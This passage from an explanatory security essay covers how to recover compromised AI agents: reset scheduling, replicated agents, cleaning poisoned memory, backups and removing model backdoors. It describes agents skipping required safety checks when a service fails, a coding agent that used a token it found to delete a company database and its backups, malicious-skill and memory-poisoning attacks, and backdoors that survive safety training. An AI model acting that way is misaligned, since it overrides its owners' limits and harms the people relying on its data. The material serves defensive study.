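A thief can use a one-hour credential for at most an hour, unless they can also renew it. Whether they can depends on how the agent proves its identity when it requests a renewal. If it uses a key stored in an ordinary file, an attacker who copied the file can renew the credential indefinitely. If the key is in a hardware module and each request must include a fresh nonce, the attacker can't renew the credential after losing access to the machine. Being able to use a key temporarily without copying it is the weak compromise that Garratt showed a protocol can survive.

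Short lifetimes also don't help while the attacker's instructions are still in the invoice agent's memory, because the agent could send out each new credential as it arrives.

### The identity of a restored agent

Suppose the wholesale company restores its invoice agent from Monday's backup. The agent then has Monday's credentials, and the attacker may have them too. The agent also has the same name. The February version of the IETF (2026) draft requires an agent's identifier to stay the same for as long as its identity exists, because permissions and audit records depend on it. The accounting system therefore receives a familiar name with an outdated credential, as it would from an intruder. Cremers and colleagues described the same situation for messaging apps.

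The company can avoid this by not accepting anything in the backup as proof of identity. A separate provisioning system, which the agent can't reach, first checks the restored machine by attestation. The machine then creates a new key pair, and the provisioning system sets the accounting system to accept the new key and refuse the old one. The provisioning system becomes the root of trust, so an attacker who copied its secrets could register a false agent.

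The company can require an employee to approve each restored agent and keep the agent offline until then, an option that a messaging app with millions of users lacks. Invoices can usually wait a few hours. In Cremers and colleagues' terms, this trades some resilience for security. It also gives up part of the automation that self-repair is meant to provide.

It could also borrow the alarm from Herzberg and colleagues' protocol. If the company runs only one invoice agent and two machines present valid credentials for it, somebody has copied its keys. The alarm would be useless if the company ran many copies of the agent under one identifier.

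### What new keys cannot take back

New keys control future access. They have no effect on anything that the attacker has already decrypted, whether model weights, supplier records or messages that Bob sent before the ratchet shut the attacker out. For a model, the outcome depends on what the attacker copied before the owner responded:

| What the attacker copied | What renewal achieves |
|---|---|
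| Too few shares to reconstruct the key | New shares make the stolen ones useless |
| The key, but not the encrypted weights | Encrypting the weights with a new key keeps the attacker out, if the owner also destroys every copy encrypted with the old key |
| The key and the encrypted weights | Nothing for the stolen copy, which the old key still opens |
| The decrypted weights | Nothing for the stolen copy, which needs no key |

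An attacker who has only the encrypted weights may also keep them and wait for the key to leak. Similarly, Perrin and colleagues warn that somebody who records encrypted messages today might decrypt them with a future quantum computer, and that the Diffie-Hellman ratchet doesn't protect against this. Signal's newer *Triple Ratchet* adds a second ratchet designed to resist quantum computers and combines the keys from both, so an attacker would have to break both to read a message. It protects only messages sent after people's apps start using it.

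## Resetting on a schedule when compromise goes unseen

An owner who notices an intrusion can reset the machine and replace its keys, but a careful intruder avoids detection. *Proactive recovery* addresses this by resetting the system on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. Each reset takes work and time, but longer gaps between resets leave an intruder in control for longer. The right interval depends largely on the resources an attacker needs to break in.

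### The FlipIt game

*FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) studies this trade-off through a game in which an owner and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can *move* at any time, which costs a fixed amount and gives that player control. The owner moves by resetting the system, and the attacker moves by breaking in. Neither player sees the other's moves, and each finds out who had control only by moving. A player who moves while already in control wastes the move.

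Each player's *benefit* is the share of time they spend in control minus the average cost of their moves per unit of time. Costs are also measured in time, so if breaking in costs the attacker as much as 10 days of control are worth, the attacker's move cost, k₁, is 10 days.

In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals, and neither knows the other's dates. Let a₀ be the number of resets per day and a₁ the number of intrusions per day, and suppose the owner moves at least as often as the attacker. Each interval between resets then contains at most one intrusion, with probability a₁/a₀. The intrusion is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the attacker keeps control for half of it on average. Overall, the attacker controls the system for this share of the time:

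a₁ / (2a₀)

Subtracting the cost of the intrusions gives the attacker's benefit:

a₁/(2a₀) − k₁a₁ = a₁ × (1/(2a₀) − k₁)

The part in brackets is the average time gained per intrusion minus the intrusion's cost. If a₀ is greater than 1/(2k₁), it is negative, and each intrusion loses money on average. Attacking more often than the owner resets doesn't help, because some intrusions then hit a system the attacker already controls, so an attacker who wants a profit will give up.

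Suppose k₁ is 10 days for the invoice agent. If the company resets the agent every 20 days, an intrusion gives the attacker 10 days of control on average, which only covers its cost. Resetting slightly more often makes attacks unprofitable. A longer interval can be much worse for the owner. If the company reset the agent every 30 days, an attacker who knew the interval but not the dates would do best to attack every 24 or 25 days, and would control the agent 59% of the time.

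### When the attacker learns the date of the last reset

Attackers can often find out when a reset happened, for example because a stolen password stopped working. If resets come at fixed intervals, an attacker who learns one reset date can predict all the later ones, break in right after each reset, and keep control until the next. If an intrusion is worthwhile only when it gives the attacker more than k₁ = 10 days of control, resetting every 20 days is too slow, because each intrusion gives almost 20 days. To make these intrusions unprofitable, the owner has to reset at intervals shorter than k₁, which here means just under every 10 days.

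Random intervals make the next reset harder to predict. In the version van Dijk and colleagues analysed mathematically, a reset is equally likely at every moment, so knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. If these resets come every 20 days on average, their formulas imply that the attacker should attack about every 34 days. The attacker then has control 48% of the time, instead of nearly all of it.

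Random resets still have to come every 10 days on average to drive the attacker out completely. They are also worse than fixed resets against an attacker who can't learn the dates, because some of the gaps between them are long.

A mixed schedule did better in simulations by van Dijk and colleagues. After each reset, the owner waits a fixed time and then a further random time. When an intrusion cost 10 days and a reset cost 5, the best schedule they found had a fixed wait of 12 days and a random wait averaging about 6. This kept the attacker out with a reset roughly every 18 days instead of every 10. They left open whether another schedule would do better.

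The table compares these schedules for an attacker whose move cost is 10 days.

| Reset schedule | Attacker who knows the average interval but no dates | Attacker who learns the last date on breaking in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, just under 10 days | Gives up | Gives up |
| Fixed, just under 20 days | Gives up | In control nearly all the time |
| Random, 20 days on average | In control 48% of the time | In control 48% of the time |
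| 12 days plus a random wait, about 18 days on average | Gives up | Gives up |

The last two rows assume that the attacker learns about resets only by spending effort on another intrusion. An attacker who could test a stolen password every hour without risk would notice a reset almost immediately and could break in again, so random reset dates would offer little protection. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, points out that such tests are risky because a failed login may prompt an investigation. *PoolFlip* (2025), a later extension of the game, gives both players a separate "check" move, which the owner can use to scan a machine or read its logs without resetting it.

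### Estimating what an intrusion costs

Bowers and colleagues give an example of a company with 10,000 keys that protect its employees' documents. An attack costs $10,000 and captures all the keys, each worth $4 a year to the attacker. Three months of control are therefore worth as much as the attack costs, so the company should replace its keys at least every three months. If the attacker can't tell when the keys are replaced, every six months is enough. At $1 per replacement, the three-month schedule costs $4 per key per year, while each stolen key would cost the company about $200 a year.

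These figures are only illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If an intelligence service valued each key at $200 a year instead of $4, the company would have to replace its keys about every two days.

FlipIt also assumes that every intrusion takes the same effort. The invoice agent's attacker may spend weeks finding hidden text that works, but can then repeat the attack by resending the email. If one hour of control is just enough to justify resending it, the company would need a reset every hour or two. It would do better to close the route the attacker used, so that the next intrusion again takes much more effort.

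The game also doesn't suit every motive. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to attackers who want lasting control rather than a single success. Someone who wants to copy a model's weights or redirect one large payment may need control only briefly, and may be gone before the next reset even if resets are frequent.

Frequent resets make sense only if they are quick and easy. Bowers and colleagues recommend *virtual machines*, simulated computers that an owner can restore from a clean image in a couple of minutes, so resetting an agent's software every day is practical. However, a reset that leaves the false note in the agent's memory does not count as a move in the game.

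### Replicas that take turns to recover

Resetting a single machine interrupts its service. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a way to avoid this by running copies of a service, called *replicas*, on several machines. The replicas carry out the same requests in the same order. The system tolerates *Byzantine faults*, in which a faulty replica may do anything, including send different false messages to different machines.

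To tolerate *f* faulty replicas, the system needs 3*f* + 1 in total. The faulty ones may never answer, so the system has to be able to proceed with 2*f* + 1 answers. But the missing answers may be from non-faulty replicas on slow connections, in which case up to *f* of the answers received could be false. The other *f* + 1 are correct and outnumber them. A user's computer accepts a result once *f* + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of them must be non-faulty. With four replicas, the system can tolerate one faulty replica, and two matching answers are enough.

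Earlier systems of this kind were safe only if no more than *f* replicas failed during the system's whole lifetime. Castro and Liskov reset the replicas in turn, so that the limit applies only to a short period. Each recovery works roughly as follows:

1. A watchdog timer hands control to a small program in read-only memory. This program saves the replica's data and restarts the machine with clean software.
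2. The replica discards its old message keys and announces new ones. It signs the announcement with a private key inside a security chip, which an intruder could use but not copy.
3. The replica announces its recovery to the others, and they replace their keys too. This stops an attacker who copied the old keys from forging messages.
4. The replica compares hashes of its saved data with those of the other replicas and fetches only the parts that are damaged or out of date.

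The replica goes back to answering requests before it has finished checking its data. If healthy replicas stopped work for the whole recovery, this could push the number of unavailable replicas above *f*.

The period to which the limit applies is called the *window of vulnerability*:

Tᵥ = 2Tₖ + Tᵣ

Here Tₖ is the longest time between key changes, and Tᵣ is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery. The key period counts twice because replicas sometimes accept older messages that other replicas vouch for. To keep the service running, no more than *f* replicas may recover at once. Four replicas must therefore recover one after another, so the time between one replica's resets must be at least four times the length of a recovery.

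Castro and Liskov tested a file storage service with four replicas and changed the keys every 15 seconds. They measured the slowdown against the same system without recoveries.

| Size of file system | Restart time | Longest recovery | Time between a replica's resets | Window | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB | 1 s | 13.3 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |
| 205 MB | 30 s | 42.6 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
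| 1 GB | 30 s | 143.7 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |

With a four-minute window, an attacker would have to take over two of the four replicas in that time to defeat the system. The experiments measured speed and did not include attacks. Castro and Liskov simulated the restarts, the security chip, the read-only memory and the watchdog in software. In a real system, an attacker could lengthen the window by disrupting the network to slow recoveries. The replicas can time each recovery and alert an administrator when one takes too long.

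With the larger file system, checking and fetching data took 107 of the 144 seconds. Model weights can be hundreds of times larger. But they rarely change once a model is in use, so they would suit Castro and Liskov's proposed shortcut of keeping a write-protected copy and checking only what has changed since.

### When the copies share a weakness

An attacker with a working exploit for one machine can use it on four identical machines almost at once. Castro and Liskov warn that replication is of little use when failures are strongly correlated. Suppose each of four replicas has a 5% chance of being compromised within a given window. If the compromises are independent, the chance of losing two or more replicas is 1.4%. If any attack that works on one replica works on all of them, the chance is 5%, the same as for a single machine.

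For ordinary software, Castro and Liskov suggest using different operating systems and administrators, and scrambling the program's code at each recovery so that the attacker has only a limited time to break each version. Reloading a language model doesn't impose this time limit, because it restores the same weights.

If the wholesale company ran four copies of its invoice agent, all four would probably follow the same hidden instruction and store the same false bank details. When one copy ran its recovery procedure, it would compare its memory with the others', find that they matched, and keep the false details as correct data.

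Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. One pair, from different companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so choosing better models may make a group less diverse.

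Different AI models also make correlated errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

As a result, a majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

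Diversity helped more in programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, which had shown that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues had AI agents write 48 versions of a program, varying the agent, model and programming language, and ran 1,000,000 random tests on each version. Many versions failed on the same tests, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Even so, groups of three versions that decided by majority vote failed 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for single versions.

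All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. An attacker can search for an input that misleads every model in the group, which would make failures more correlated than ordinary mistakes are. But an attack tuned to one model may not work on another. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that designers should measure how much of the vote can go to a single wrong answer, rather than assume that models from different brands fail independently.

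### Groups of AI agents that vote

Researchers have begun to adapt Byzantine fault tolerance to groups of language-model agents. The older methods require replicas to give identical results, but agents may word the same answer differently or disagree even when none is faulty. Many of the new methods therefore let the agents judge each other's answers.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) weighted each answer by the agent's confidence. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the best version, a small classifier estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. With this version, a group of seven agents got every test question right even when six of them were faulty.

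This seems to beat the classical limit, which requires fewer than one third of agents to be faulty, but it relies on a much weaker attacker. The faulty agents were mostly less capable models whose confidence still gave useful information about their answers. Zheng and colleagues also used only 10 questions per task, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones often didn't.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence weighting against an agent that lied about its confidence. Of seven agents, four used a strong model, two used a weaker one, and one gave poor answers while always reporting full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before they communicated to 14.3% afterwards.

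In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores how confident the senders claim to be. It discards up to three answers that it scored below its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. This kept average accuracy at 69.5% in the same setting. The method requires 91 model calls per question for seven agents and six rounds of discussion.

Lee and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on competition mathematics, with four honest agents and three attackers. The honest agents solved every problem before discussion. After discussion, their accuracy fell to 10% with confidence weighting and to 93% with the new method. The only attackers tested replayed a weak model's answers. An attacker that wrote persuasive false arguments might do more damage.

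Agents can also fail to agree when none of them is faulty. In Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups of 4 to 16 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of their starting numbers. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and merely telling its agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

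When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a wrong number. Both models were small by current standards, so stronger ones may do better. Still, it would be safer to have conventional software count the votes and decide when to stop, and to use the models only to judge the content.

The software also needs a sound voting rule. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that many systems have one agent propose an answer for the others to accept or reject. If the proposer is faulty, the group may accept a poor answer even though other agents had better ones.

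None of these experiments with agents included scheduled resets, so they have no equivalent of Castro and Liskov's window of vulnerability. Resets also would not solve the problem of shared information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models can fail together if they all rely on the same corrupted document, search index or tool. Asking three models whether the supplier's invoice looks genuine would therefore add little protection. The wholesale company would learn more by comparing the invoice's bank details with the original contract, as long as the agent cannot edit the contract.

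## Restoring an AI agent's memory and instructions

If an attacker plants false bank details in the notes of a company's invoice agent, resetting the agent's machine restores clean software but leaves the false details in the notes. The company can't prevent such entries by locking the notes file, because the agent has to write to it every day. It can restore the notes from a backup, but it first has to find one that predates the false entry. The agent may then act on old notes that no longer match its files or the outside world.

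### When a malicious write looks legitimate

Chen and colleagues describe the problem formally. Take a file *R* that belongs to the agent state. Let L(*R*) be the legitimate operations on it and A(*R*) the operations that an attacker causes through the agent. A defence sees only some features of an operation *x*, such as the account that made the change, the file, the type of operation and the number of bytes. Call these features π(*x*). The defence cannot separate good from bad if

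∃ *a* ∈ A(*R*), ∃ *ℓ* ∈ L(*R*) : π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*)

At least one malicious operation *a* has the same visible features as some legitimate operation *ℓ*, so a rule based only on those features has to allow both or block both. The false bank details and a note about delivery times could be such a pair.

The condition depends on what the defence examines. A program that reads the notes might tell the two apart, but it would need a reliable source for the supplier's real account number.

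Chen and colleagues tested how much standard Linux defences can do despite this problem. They classified attacks by target (memory, instructions or configuration), by method (modifying, adding, deleting or blocking access) and by the size of the change, from a whole file down to four bytes or fewer. This gave 23 valid combinations. In 35 of the 55 attacks they ran, malicious text led the agent to make the change itself. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly from the agent's account. For comparison, the agent also did normal coding, knowledge work, system operations and general assistance. Five Linux monitoring tools (inotify, fanotify, auditd, eBPF and Sysdig) recorded what happened.

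To test prevention, the researchers tried six ways of altering or replacing the agent's main memory file. Making the file read-only stopped direct writes, but the agent could still delete or replace it. Three stronger controls (the file system's "immutable" setting, AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six methods, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

The detectors had a similar problem. The table shows five of the nine they tested.

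| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a protected file | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | An action that matches a rule about changing agent state | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
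| Decision tree (CART) | Writes of unusual size or timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised an alarm in all 32 normal runs in which the agent changed its own state and in none of the other 28, so it detected changes rather than attacks. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. Its rate of one false alarm in 20 runs would still be too high to let its alarms trigger an automatic restoration.

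In all 21 attacks and all 21 matching clean runs, the monitoring records identified the changed file and traced the write to the agent. These records would help an investigator work out what happened, but they don't show which writes were malicious.

Chen and colleagues suggest making updates to agent state a separate step that a trusted program controls. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes software that can do this with human approval. The agent cannot see a proposed memory until a reviewer has compared it with the existing ones and accepted it. Reviewing every memory would take too long for most companies, but the wholesale company could require approval only for changes to bank details.

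### Backups that the agent cannot delete

In each recovery test, Chen and colleagues made a backup, added one legitimate update, corrupted the agent's state and then restored the backup. This recovered the exact files in all eight attacks tested when the backups belonged to an account that the agent couldn't use. Backups that belonged to the agent's own account could repair ordinary corruption, but not an attack that also deleted the backups.

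Each restoration lost the one legitimate update made after the backup. The test design fixed the number of updates at one, so this result can't be used to estimate losses in practice. In 236 normal sessions, the agent changed an average of 0.15 state files per session when coding and 2.09 when doing system operations.

An accident at PocketOS, which makes car rental software, shows how easily an agent can reach its owner's backups. The company's founder reported that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups with a single command, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

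Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of the incident from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for everything in the account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out at once. The command also made the backups appear unavailable. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters and later recovered all the data.

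Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now also applies to deletions through the programming interface. Abdelwahab adds that the company delays deleting backups too. The delay helps if somebody notices the deletion within two days. If nobody noticed for a week, an attacker who deleted the invoice agent's backups on the day of the attack could still destroy them permanently.

Backups should therefore be impossible to delete with any credential the agent can find. The wholesale company could have a backup system copy the agent's notes from outside, using an account whose keys never appear on the agent's machine.

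### Choosing a recovery point

Suppose the company backs up the notes every midnight. The attacker's invoice arrives on day 3, and an employee finds the false entry at noon on day 10. The backups from days 3 to 9 all contain the entry, so the latest clean one dates from the end of day 2. If the agent writes 20 legitimate notes a day, restoring that backup loses seven and a half days of work, or about 150 notes.

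The clean backup may no longer exist. According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. On day 10, the daily backups would go back only to day 4, and all of them would contain the false entry. The owner would need a weekly or monthly backup from before the attack.

Railway warns in its database guide that restoring a backup also removes all newer backups. The owner should copy the newer backups elsewhere first, because they show when the false entry appeared and contain legitimate notes that the owner may want to recover.

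Finding the entry's first appearance is easy once somebody knows what to search for, but automating the search is harder because the program has to recognise the malicious content by itself. *ElephantAgent* (2026) tested this with a language model that audits the record of each session. In all 10 attacked sessions, the model identified the step at which malicious text had entered, and it raised no alarm in 10 clean sessions. The system then restored the latest checkpoint before that step, which took a median of 1.8 seconds, and permanently retired the contaminated history so that nobody could resume from it. Each session had only five recorded steps, though, so the search was much easier than finding one entry among a week of notes.

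### Full rollback or selective repair

Going back to day 2 removes the false entry and everything that followed from it, along with the 150 legitimate notes. The alternative is to remove only the damage. Deleting the one false entry may not be enough, as a formula in *MemoryDojo* (2026) makes clear:

M*ₜ* = U(M*ₜ*₋₁, τ*ₜ*)

M*ₜ* is the agent's memory after session *t*, τ*ₜ* is the record of that session, and U is whatever procedure the agent uses to update its memory. Each version of the memory depends on the one before, so the false entry can affect all later versions without further action by the attacker. By day 10, the agent may have copied the account number into a monthly summary or written a rule that this supplier's changes need no confirmation.

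Deleting the original malicious entry often works when the owner knows which one it is. In *MemPoison* (2026), doing so corrected more than 90% of the responses that the entry had corrupted.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the malicious entry themselves. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious memories in 310 test cases, then asked agents to clean up without telling them what was wrong. It tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the cases where it had entered their memory. They kept all the required legitimate memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. A test that checked only whether the malicious content was gone would have missed the damage to legitimate memories.

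The best combination succeeded in 93.3% of cases and the worst in 21.2%, although both used the same memory system, A-MEM. An owner therefore has to test the exact combination in use, since a component's good result in one setup doesn't carry over to another.

*Dependency-guided rollback repair* is a more systematic approach, which *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) divides into five stages. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

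1. The repair program draws a graph that links each memory to the plans, actions and later memories that used it.
2. Starting from the false bank details, it traces everything that may depend on them, including the monthly summary and a planned payment.
3. It checks whether any of these items have independent support. The supplier's new phone number may appear in the same summary, but the agent also has it from a signed contract, so the number can stay.
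4. It plans which items to remove, correct or recompute. It quarantines the false memory, so that investigators can read it but the agent can't use it.
5. In the last stage, *selective replay*, it reruns only the affected work, such as writing the summary, with the corrected memory.

This would keep most of the 150 notes, but somebody has to identify the false memory first, and the graph has to be complete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists what a repair should trace: summaries, search indexes, rules, skills, permissions, saved plans, and files shared with other agents. It recommends that anyone who declares an agent repaired state which of these they checked and which they could not reach. If the agent has trained its model on its own records, the false details may have affected the weights too.

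It helps if every memory records its source, which Munirathinam found to be the most useful information for repairing a contaminated memory store. The company could then remove everything that came from the attacker's email address. This is harder when an agent merges notes from several sources into one. Some products make even simple deletion difficult. Cognee, for example, does not reveal its records' internal identifiers, so an outside program can't delete them individually.

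When the dependency links are uncertain, the owner can rebuild the agent's context from content known to be good. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that does this for messages between agents. If the system can't tell which message caused a bad result, it treats every untrusted message the agent could see as suspect. It then builds a new working context using only items on an approved list, such as verified claims. This removes more legitimate information than dependency-guided repair does, but a missing link in the dependency graph is less likely to let malicious content through.

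### Why a correct restoration can be unsafe

Even if the recovery point is clean, an agent can make dangerous mistakes after returning to it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrated this with Hermes, an agent that saves a copy of its working files before it changes them. The attacker supplied a malicious *skill*, a set of written instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. The attack went as follows:

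1. The user asks the agent to remove malware from a software project and release the cleaned version. Hermes saves a copy of the infected files.
2. The agent removes the malware, scans the project and records that it passed.
3. The skill directs the agent to a file that doesn't exist, which interrupts the release. It then recommends going back to the saved copy.
4. The user follows this advice. The infected files return, but the agent still has its record of the successful scan, so it releases the malware.

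The scan result was about a different version of the files, though nobody had forged it or tampered with the saved copy. Wu and colleagues call the missing property *execution continuity*, which requires everything the agent carries across a restoration to be consistent with one valid, uninterrupted history.

They identified five ways a restoration can break this property. To measure how often each occurs, they ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a random checkpoint from each run, and let the agent continue.

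| What goes wrong | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent relies on | The agent remembers checking a settings file, but the file has reverted to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combines parts from different times | A record of passed tests is restored with the code from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
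| A repeated step turns out differently | A randomised test that found a defect misses it the second time | 67.7% |
| The agent loses the record of an outside action | The agent requests a second access key and forgets that the first is still active | 2.3% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to security, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task. Still, they picked 30 of the failures and built an attack on each using a malicious skill, and all 30 attacks succeeded. The last type was rare partly because few test tasks involved lasting changes to outside services, which are a large part of the invoice agent's job.

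Saving more of the system helps with some of these failures. E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine including its memory, had none of the first two types. But it can't save the state of anything outside that machine, and its agents still made different choices when they repeated a step.

The wholesale company would face the first two problems if it restored the agent's notes but not its task list. A payment the agent had prepared with the false details might still be pending on that list, marked as checked. The safest course is to discard all approvals and check results from after the recovery point and make the agent obtain them again. Wu and colleagues also recommend that agents save exact dates and version numbers. They found 1,357 vague references in the agents' records, such as "now" or "current state", whose meaning can change after a restoration.

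### Payments and other outside actions

A restored agent with no record of a payment may pay again, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. In another attack by Wu and colleagues, an agent built with LangGraph paid an invoice the user had approved. The attacker controlled the service that issued the receipt and made it return an error. The agent had not yet saved its progress, so it went back to the point just after the approval and paid again.

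A crash between paying an invoice and saving progress can cause an error whichever step the agent does first. If it pays first, the crash can lead to a second payment. If it saves first, the crash can leave the invoice unpaid while the agent's records show it as settled. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that involved payments, messages or changes to outside resources, and made each one fail between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows, and saving first went wrong in 93. These rates apply only to failures between the two steps, but an attacker may be able to time a failure to happen then.

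After a restoration, the agent can safely retry an action only if the outside service helps. For instance, the company can assign each invoice a fixed reference number and store it where a restoration can't change it. If the bank refuses a second payment with the same number, the agent can try again without paying the invoice twice.

Rolling back the agent does not reverse a payment, a sent message or a disclosed file. It also does not remove a key or forwarding rule that the agent created in another company's system. The owner can limit some of the harm separately, such as by revoking the key, deleting the rule or asking for the money back.

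### When agents work around a missing protection

Checks are especially important before actions that can't be reversed, but agents sometimes skip a check when the service that performs it is unavailable. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this without giving the agent any instructions. Suppose an agent must scan each file for confidential information before uploading it. An attacker who shares the scanning service's usage limit could use it up, causing the scan to fail. The agent may then upload the file unscanned to finish the job.

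The company can create the same conditions during a repair, when it disables tools and revokes keys. If the restored invoice agent can't open the contract database to confirm a supplier's bank details, it may pay without confirming them.

Ma and colleagues tested seven language models on 12 tasks involving files, uploads and databases. When they made the protective service fail, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When they made random services fail, agents dropped it in 9 of 247 runs, partly because the protective service failed less often. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so an owner who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong.

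The models skipped a required protection even in 84 of the 251 runs where nothing failed. Better information didn't reliably help. In a further experiment, agents continued with an unprotected action in 68 runs after a verification tool had correctly shown them that the protection was missing.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, leaves the agent free to change its plan but enforces the protections outside it. It has three parts:

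- The first keeps a list of what must be true before each sensitive action, and of the evidence so far. Evidence applies only to a particular version of a file and a particular destination, so a scan no longer counts if the file changes afterwards.
- The second tries out the agent's alternative plan on copies of the data. It would accept a different backup tool, for example, but reject a plan that makes the backup after changing the file.
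- The third checks the conditions again immediately before each real action and blocks the action if any are missing.

In 864 further runs with four models, agents lost a required protection 97 times without ARGUS and never in the 576 runs with it. A gate should achieve this if every sensitive action passes through it, so the amount of work the agents still completed is more informative. When the protective service failed and ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When ARGUS also explained what was missing and how to obtain it, the model finished 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while the other models gained little.

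The original design did not detect when someone revoked a permission that the agent had already received. In 112 scripted tests with outdated permissions, it allowed every action. A revised version that checked the current permission just before each action blocked all 112. An agent restored from Monday's backup would need this check, because its saved permissions may include ones that the company revoked on Tuesday.

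ARGUS protects only the actions that its operators have connected to it, and someone has to specify the conditions for each action in advance. For the invoice agent, the company would have to write a rule requiring bank details to match the signed contract, and make sure the agent has no other way to send a payment.

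## Removing backdoors from a trained model

An investigator who finds false bank details in the invoice agent's notes can delete them. A backdoor in the agent's language model is harder to remove, because it lies in billions of weights that nobody can read. The fix depends on when the attacker acted. If the attacker altered the weights after release, the owner can reload the copy that the developer signed. If the attacker poisoned the training data or tampered with the training, the signed copy has the backdoor too, so the owner has to retrain the model or repair it.

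Suppose the wholesale company fine-tuned its agent's model on several years of invoices and its employees' decisions about them. An attacker slipped a few hundred invoices into this archive, all containing the phrase "per our spring agreement" and marked as approved without checks. The finished model handles ordinary invoices well but approves any invoice with that phrase, which is the backdoor's *trigger*. Other triggers, such as a writing style or a grammatical pattern, are harder to spot.

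### Retraining without the poisoned data

The most dependable repair is to retrain the model without the poisoned data. If the data entered during a company's fine-tuning, the company can go back to the model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning. If it entered during the original training, the developer needs a checkpoint from before the first poisoned example and has to repeat all the training after it. If training ran in 1,000 equal segments and the first poisoned example was in segment 200, the developer would have to repeat about 80% of the training.

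The developer also has to find the poisoned examples, or the new model will learn the same backdoor. These examples may be a tiny share of the data, since attackers need relatively few of them, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson note in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). People who download an open-weight model usually don't receive its training data, so they need a repair that works on the finished model.

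### Fine-tuning on clean examples

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on examples of good behaviour. But those examples don't contain the trigger, so the training does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors survived all three methods: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from people's ratings of the answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved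 when given the real trigger, so it looked safer than it was.

### Editing out a known trigger

An owner who knows the trigger can insert it into ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer them as it normally would. This is a form of *unlearning*.

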